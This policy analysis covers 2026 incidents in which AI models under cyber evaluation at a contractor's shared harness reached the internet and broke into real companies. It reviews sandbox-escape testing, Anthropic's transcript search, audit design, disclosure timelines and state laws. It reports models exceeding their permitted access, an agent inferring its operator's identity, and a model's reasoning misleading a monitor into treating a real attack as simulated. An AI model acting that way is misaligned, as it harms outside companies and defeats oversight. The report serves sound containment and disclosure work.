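Anthropic asks its partners to use the model itself to find escape routes that a tester wouldn't think of. The model first studies the configuration for weaknesses. The partner then tells it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. This test might well have found the credentials in Mythos 5's exercise, because the model was online by its 30th action in the real incident, according to Anthropic's timeline.

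AISI has tried related methods. In March 2026 it introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their containers. The following month it reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had worked out which organisation was running it, despite initial countermeasures, and had inferred the identity of a human operator. The agent learned this without breaking out of the sandbox, and a connection test would also have missed it.

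A failed escape attempt is weaker evidence about an environment's security than a successful one, because a way out that a model finds once in 10,000 runs will almost certainly not appear in 100 trials. Anthropic therefore advises partners to test at length before they begin. An environment that passed with last year's model also needs retesting with a more capable one.

### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

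In July, for the largest published run review, Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The company noticed only in August, while assembling material for METR, that the search had left out a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. A fourth incident was in that set, so reading the searched transcripts more carefully would not have found it.

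In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, that the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

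Looking first for any trace of the internet was sensible for the reason given above, but it would miss a model that got out through a machine with an internal address and left no public address in its transcript. The second stage relied on Claude to judge Claude, and Anthropic had already found that Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead a monitor into treating a real attack as simulated. Anthropic also tested several other safeguards on the three main incidents. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two.

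Finding all four known incidents is only modest evidence that the search was thorough. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like before it started searching. A better test would be to plant transcripts of staged breaches among the real ones and count how many the search finds.

"Similar or worse severity" also doesn't rule out less severe problems. In a separate review of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found that models had made use of several misconfigured sandboxes, though none of these cases led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

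### The guidance so far

Anthropic's conditions for outside testers are the most detailed guidance to come out of the incidents. They apply to every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's own interface, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also run a live monitor that can end the test, and confirm that each exercise is solvable, since agents often look elsewhere when a target is offline.

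One condition is that testers should tell the model that it "should not access the internet" rather than that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, as it did at Irregular, when a statement that the model has no access would be false.

The British measures came on 1 October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, made three promised changes: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs tests and their environments. It could then resume most evaluation work. The reassessment matters most because AISI's July test went wrong in its design, but it is also the hardest of the three changes for an outsider to verify.

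ASD addresses its November guidance mainly to the senior leaders who authorise tests. It recommends that they

- model how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access
- limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke
- test emergency shutdown procedures
- feed lessons from incidents and evaluations into later tests.

Testing the shutdown is an environment check for a control that people seldom use. A similar test could have caught the broken command for ending the exercise in Anthropic's fourth incident.

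Industry-wide guidance is more limited. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a report on third-party assessments in August 2025. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarises the roles that report gives to outside evaluators: confirming that a developer's own evaluations are sound, testing the developer's claims with independent methods, and adding to what its staff can do. These roles all concern the quality of the evidence about a model and do not include keeping the model inside the evaluator's machines.

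In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which testing standards CAISI would use. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) proposes working with industry on practices that could later inform formal standards, and says AISI isn't seeking to set mandatory requirements.

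In August, Irregular promised an open white paper on best practices, particularly on when a test should have internet access. It gave no publication date, and public accounts of the incidents mention the paper only as planned or in preparation. A contractor that has had such a failure could contribute a good deal, especially if it explains what it fixed.

### Who can audit a contractor that serves competitors

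The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* notes that evaluators work under contract to the companies whose models they test, and that no independent regulator checks whether the test environment is safe. Anthropic reviewed its own incidents, agreed on safeguards with its partner, and decided when the external tests could restart.

A developer can inspect its contractor, and it knows better than anyone what it asked for. But it has no right to see its competitors' tests, so it can't tell whether those tests have the same problem. The contractor can see all of its clients' tests. Irregular, one such contractor, is setting up an internal team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. That team would be useful, but it would report to a company that needs to finish jobs in two or three days.

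An outside auditor would avoid both problems but would need access, the thing developers are most reluctant to give. In a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel and colleagues describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access because of security concerns, and evaluators lack the information to do their work properly. The paper draws on three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts. They sort the dangers of access into seven categories, including model theft, stolen credentials, accidental exposure, and access that persists after the work is over. They also rate the severity of each danger for six types of access, from querying a model to using the developer's computing infrastructure.

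This gives the two sides something specific to negotiate about. A developer that fears theft can refuse access to a model's internal workings and still grant other kinds. But the paper came out in May, before the incidents became public, and its categories mostly describe how an evaluator's access could harm the developer, whereas the incidents at Irregular harmed third parties. Google, one of Irregular's customers, supported the project, though RUSI states that the views are the authors' own.

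Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who work for several competing AI companies could inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. They think this risk is manageable with safeguards used in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of what each reviewer opened, and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them. Evaluators may find time harder to get than access. The paper reports that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

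Auditing a harness requires less access to confidential information than auditing a model. To check whether a test machine can reach the internet, an auditor needs the machine and the agreed list of what it may contact, but not the model, its prompts or its transcripts. Reviewing runs is much more intrusive, because transcripts contain the reasoning of unreleased models. It would make sense for one outside auditor to check the contractor's environment for all its customers, and for each developer to review its own transcripts.

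METR is an obvious candidate for some of this. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are generous, but Anthropic describes access to its own transcripts and staff and doesn't mention Irregular's machines or the other three developers' tests. The review is therefore better placed to explain Claude's conduct than to establish whether the shared environment was sound. METR also tests models for Anthropic, so it has a working relationship with the company it is investigating.

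A government body would have fewer commercial ties but not necessarily more power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observe in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can't compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. AISI has also published research with Irregular, and its own July test failed. AISI could still be an auditor, but relying on any one of these organisations as the only auditor would be unwise.

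### Whether one good audit protects everyone

One audit of a shared harness serves every customer. Suppose, as before, that a harness has a containment flaw with probability 0.1, and that an audit finds four out of five flaws, which the contractor then repairs. If four developers share the harness, one audit lowers the expected number of developers exposed from 0.4 to 0.08. If they use four separate harnesses and only one is audited, the expected number falls only to 0.32.

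But when the auditor misses a flaw in the shared harness, all four developers have the flaw and now believe they don't. The probability that all four are exposed is 0.02, compared with 0.00002 for separate harnesses with a single audit among them.

How much it helps to hire more auditors depends on whether they miss different flaws. Suppose all the auditors use the same checklist, which doesn't cover one flaw in ten, and each auditor independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each auditor then finds four out of five flaws.

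| Auditors of the shared harness | Chance all four developers stay exposed, if auditors miss flaws independently | The same chance, if auditors share a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Two | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Four | 0.00016 | 0.010 |

When auditors share a checklist, the second auditor provides nearly all the available benefit, and no number of auditors can reduce the risk below 0.01. These figures are invented, but a similar pattern occurred with SWE-bench Verified, whose human reviewers missed the defect in the project histories.

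AI evaluators already share a lot, beginning with the Inspect framework. AISI uses every part of its own sandboxing toolkit and has helped CAISI with it, so British and American government testers may have the same blind spots. AISI has also released Inspect Scout and Transect, tools for analysing transcripts that other reviewers can use. Anthropic's conditions give all its partners the same list to work through. The list is good, and partners that follow it should make fewer mistakes, but they may all miss anything it leaves out.

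A second auditor should use a different method from the first. If the first has studied the configuration, the second could try connections from every machine or have a model attack the sandbox. Someone who has never seen the checklist could also look for problems it doesn't cover.

An audit covers only the environment that the auditor saw. If the contractor adjusts the settings for each customer, a pass on one customer's machines doesn't guarantee a pass on another's, and an earlier pass is of little use once the settings change. A full audit can happen perhaps a few times a year, but the connection test is quick enough to run on every machine before every job.

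## Who tells the other customers when a shared harness fails

A customer, not an auditor, discovered Irregular's open internet connection. For several days in July 2026, Anthropic knew about a fault that could also affect its competitors' tests, and the competitors had no easy way to learn of it unless someone told them.

Telling other customers about a breach matters more when they share a harness. In the invented example of four developers, if all four share one environment, a breach at one proves that the environment is flawed, so the probability of a flaw rises from 0.1 to 1 for all of them. If their environments are separate, the other three learn nothing new from the breach.

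A short warning is enough for the other developers to stop their current tests. They also need to search their earlier runs for breaches, which requires details such as dates, scenarios and which machines were online.

### From private notice to public statements

On 21 July, OpenAI publicly disclosed an unrelated failure, the breach at Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to start its own review on 23 July, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic had identified three incidents by Friday 24 July. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July, though it had not yet managed to reach one of them when it published its account. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July.

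OpenAI learned of a second breach by one of its models eight days after disclosing the first, partly because its disclosure had led a competitor to look. This is a strong argument for disclosing such incidents publicly. The Hugging Face breach did not involve Irregular, so a warning sent only to Irregular's customers would not have mentioned it.

An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that all "relevant labs were notified in late July". The public heard much later in Google's case.

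| Developer | When it knew | When it spoke publicly | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | 6 days |
| Meta | Late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August | About a week |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September | About seven weeks |

Private notice was fairly quick, but the most important step was notifying Irregular, which ran the environment and could stop every customer's tests at once. Anthropic halted its own tests four days before the date it gives for notifying Irregular. If Irregular had run two jobs of 3,000 simulations each for other customers in that time, and 1 run in 10,000 led to a breach, the chance of at least one further breach would have been about 45%. No public account reports a breach in those four days. Anthropic also says it worked with Irregular on the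 review, so the two may have spoken earlier.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular then cut off all internet access for the models it tests and doesn't plan to restore it until it has a new process for containing them. That decision protected all its customers, including any that had not yet heard about the problem.

### What Irregular would not say

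By early August, three developers had named Irregular publicly. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports asking the company whether those three were the only ones affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was ongoing and that they could not "go into further details". The spokesperson added that there were "no current open issues", but declined to clarify whether "issues" meant wrong settings or undisclosed incidents.

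Irregular's later statements imply that it had already told Google by then. It may have owed Google confidentiality, and a contractor that reveals its customers' incidents to reporters will lose customers. But it could have said that it had notified every affected customer without saying how many.

A week later, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" before publishing its own account, out of respect for their processes. Google did not comment publicly for another five weeks. Later in the same post, Irregular said the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures, which is more accurate. Irregular may have meant only the customers involved in the incident it was describing, but an ordinary reader would have concluded that the customers who had commented were the only ones affected.

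The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* collects objections from security specialists. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that Irregular's post gave no dates and no criteria for outsiders to check the improvements. He also noticed that it gave three explanations for the matching company name: an oversight, a domain too obscure to find, and a match that can arise when people register new domains. Rechecking names before each run directly addresses only the last explanation. Another customer would have needed to know which explanation was right to decide whether its own tests were safe.

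The Record compares the post unfavourably with AISI's report on its July test, which named the models, counted the events and gave detection times. The comparison is fair, although AISI was reporting on its own test and had no paying customers to consult. The Record also wrongly says the post doesn't mention whether anyone had notified the affected third parties. Irregular states twice that they had been notified.

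### Google's timing and its reply

Google confirmed its three breaches only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says Google "kept it quiet for months", which slightly overstates the delay because Google did not learn of the May breaches until late July.

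Google maintains that the breaches did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google called them a case of "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, because Gemini stopped once it identified the mistake. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model "acted appropriately". Google also says it contacted the affected companies and that the breaches did no damage.

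This is a reasonable defence of the model, but a poor test for whether to disclose. A developer that publishes only cases of misalignment will never publish a flaw that is purely one of containment, even if many competitors use the same equipment. Google's silence probably did little harm, because Irregular had closed the connection and three other developers had described it. The same policy could have done much more harm if Google had been the first to find the flaw.

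The delay left the public record wrong for seven weeks. During that time, people judging Irregular or drafting rules for contractors thought that three developers had been affected.

### What three state laws require

Only one of the three main state laws, California's SB 53, was in force in July 2026. It requires frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, to report a "critical safety incident" involving one of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

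The duty depends on whose model was involved, so a developer can't avoid it by having a contractor run the test. But the definition is narrow. It covers

- access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
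- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The breaches at Irregular probably meet none of these conditions. Nobody has reported an injury, the known damage is far below $1 billion, and the models mostly misidentified the environment they were running in rather than deceiving their developers. If the duty had applied, Anthropic and OpenAI would have met the 15-day limit with their public statements alone. Google would have had to report privately to the state more than a month before its public statement.

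New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the period to 72 hours, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 might have covered a case like Irregular's, because it included critical failures of technical or administrative controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, so breaches like these would probably fall outside it too.

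Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar but adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits cover developers, so a contractor that trains no frontier models would not need one. An auditor might still ask about the contractor's environment if the developer's published safety framework makes promises about outside tests, but the contractor could refuse to open its systems unless its contract required it to. An annual audit could also miss this kind of fault. Irregular's flaw lasted about six months, so an auditor visiting on a random day that year would have had about an even chance of arriving while it was present.

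The reporting duties would do little to inform a contractor's other customers. Reports go to the state, and California exempts them from its public records law. A contractor could report an incident itself, since California accepts reports from the public, but it has no duty to. The developer has 15 days to report after it discovers an incident, so a contractor that waits to tell the developer may also delay the report.

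Other laws may matter more to the companies whose systems the models entered. US states require organisations to notify people when someone steals certain kinds of personal data, which an organisation can't do if it doesn't know about the theft. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions themselves. The Record reported in August that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had notified regulators.

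### What contracts could require

A contract could create the duty to warn that these laws leave out. The customer would agree to tell the contractor about a suspected containment flaw on the day it stops its own tests. The contractor would have a day to warn everyone who had used the environment, including customers with no known breach, and a few more days to tell them which dates and machines were involved. The contractor would also notify affected outsiders, or agree with the customer on who should.

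OpenAI plans clearer processes for incident notification with its outside testers, and Irregular wants better ways to coordinate across organisations, but neither has published terms. The duty to notify other customers should begin when someone finds the flaw. If it began with a confirmed breach, most customers would hear nothing until they had searched thousands of transcripts.

### Existing ways to share a warning

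Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual practice for software flaws. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes the details. If several companies use the product, a coordinator can warn them all at the same time before publication.

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. In July 2025 it also began a trial in which it names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. One aim is to alert companies that build on the product. Early notice of this kind would suit evaluation harnesses well. Irregular says it resolved its flaw before the first public disclosure on 30 July, and once the connection was closed there was little reason to keep the flaw's existence secret.

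An industry-wide information-sharing centre could warn developers beyond one contractor's customers, but contractors would need a way to contribute. American banks have had such a centre since 1999, and its members can pass on warnings without revealing which bank had the problem. AI developers have the beginnings of one in the Frontier Model Forum. Its members, including all four of Irregular's affected customers, signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Public accounts of what happened in July don't mention anyone using the agreement.

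Aviation relies on confidentiality to get people to report their own mistakes. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. The system removes names from pilots' and controllers' reports and issues alerts about hazards. Someone who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar system could collect near misses, such as an open connection that no model used. It would work less well for actual breaches, because entering someone else's computer may be a crime. Removing names also works poorly when a contractor has only a few customers, because they can guess which of them was involved.

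Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, face a stricter system. Browser makers expect them to publish incident reports. One version of the guidance sets a two-week limit and requires a separate report for each problem with a distinct root cause. Under that rule, Irregular would have had to report the open connection and the matching name separately. Browser makers can enforce their rules by refusing to trust an authority's certificates, and AI developers have comparable power over a contractor that wants their business.

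A contractor can alert its own customers fastest by warning them directly, and none of these systems should delay that warning. For everyone else, the Project Zero approach seems best because it gives other testers a reason to check their own machines within days.

### Confidentiality, liability and competition law

Developers have good reasons to keep transcripts private, partly because transcripts may contain victims' passwords. Irregular argues that companies should share such evidence only under a carefully tailored framework set up in advance. That is sensible for transcripts, but a first warning doesn't need to include them. The sender can report that an environment had unintended internet access between two dates, without naming a model, a customer or a victim.

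Liability is a harder objection, because a warning may later serve as evidence that a company knew about a fault. Martin got no answer when he asked the companies about possible legal action or contact from law enforcement. Lawyers may well advise saying as little as possible. But a contractor that stays silent and then lets another customer's model break into a company will be in a worse position than one that gave prompt warning. Lawmakers could also give legal protection to companies that share warnings. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did this for many kinds of security information, though it did not excuse companies from responsibility for the underlying breach.

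The 2015 law also exempted such exchanges from antitrust claims. It lapsed for several weeks after its original term ended in September 2025, so companies can't treat its protection as permanent. Even without it, the risk from a plain warning seems low. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise concerns, and a contractor can write to each customer separately without the competitors speaking to one another. The risk grows if the competitors use the same channel to discuss release dates or agree on when to resume testing. Each developer should decide for itself whether to stop testing after a warning and when to start again.
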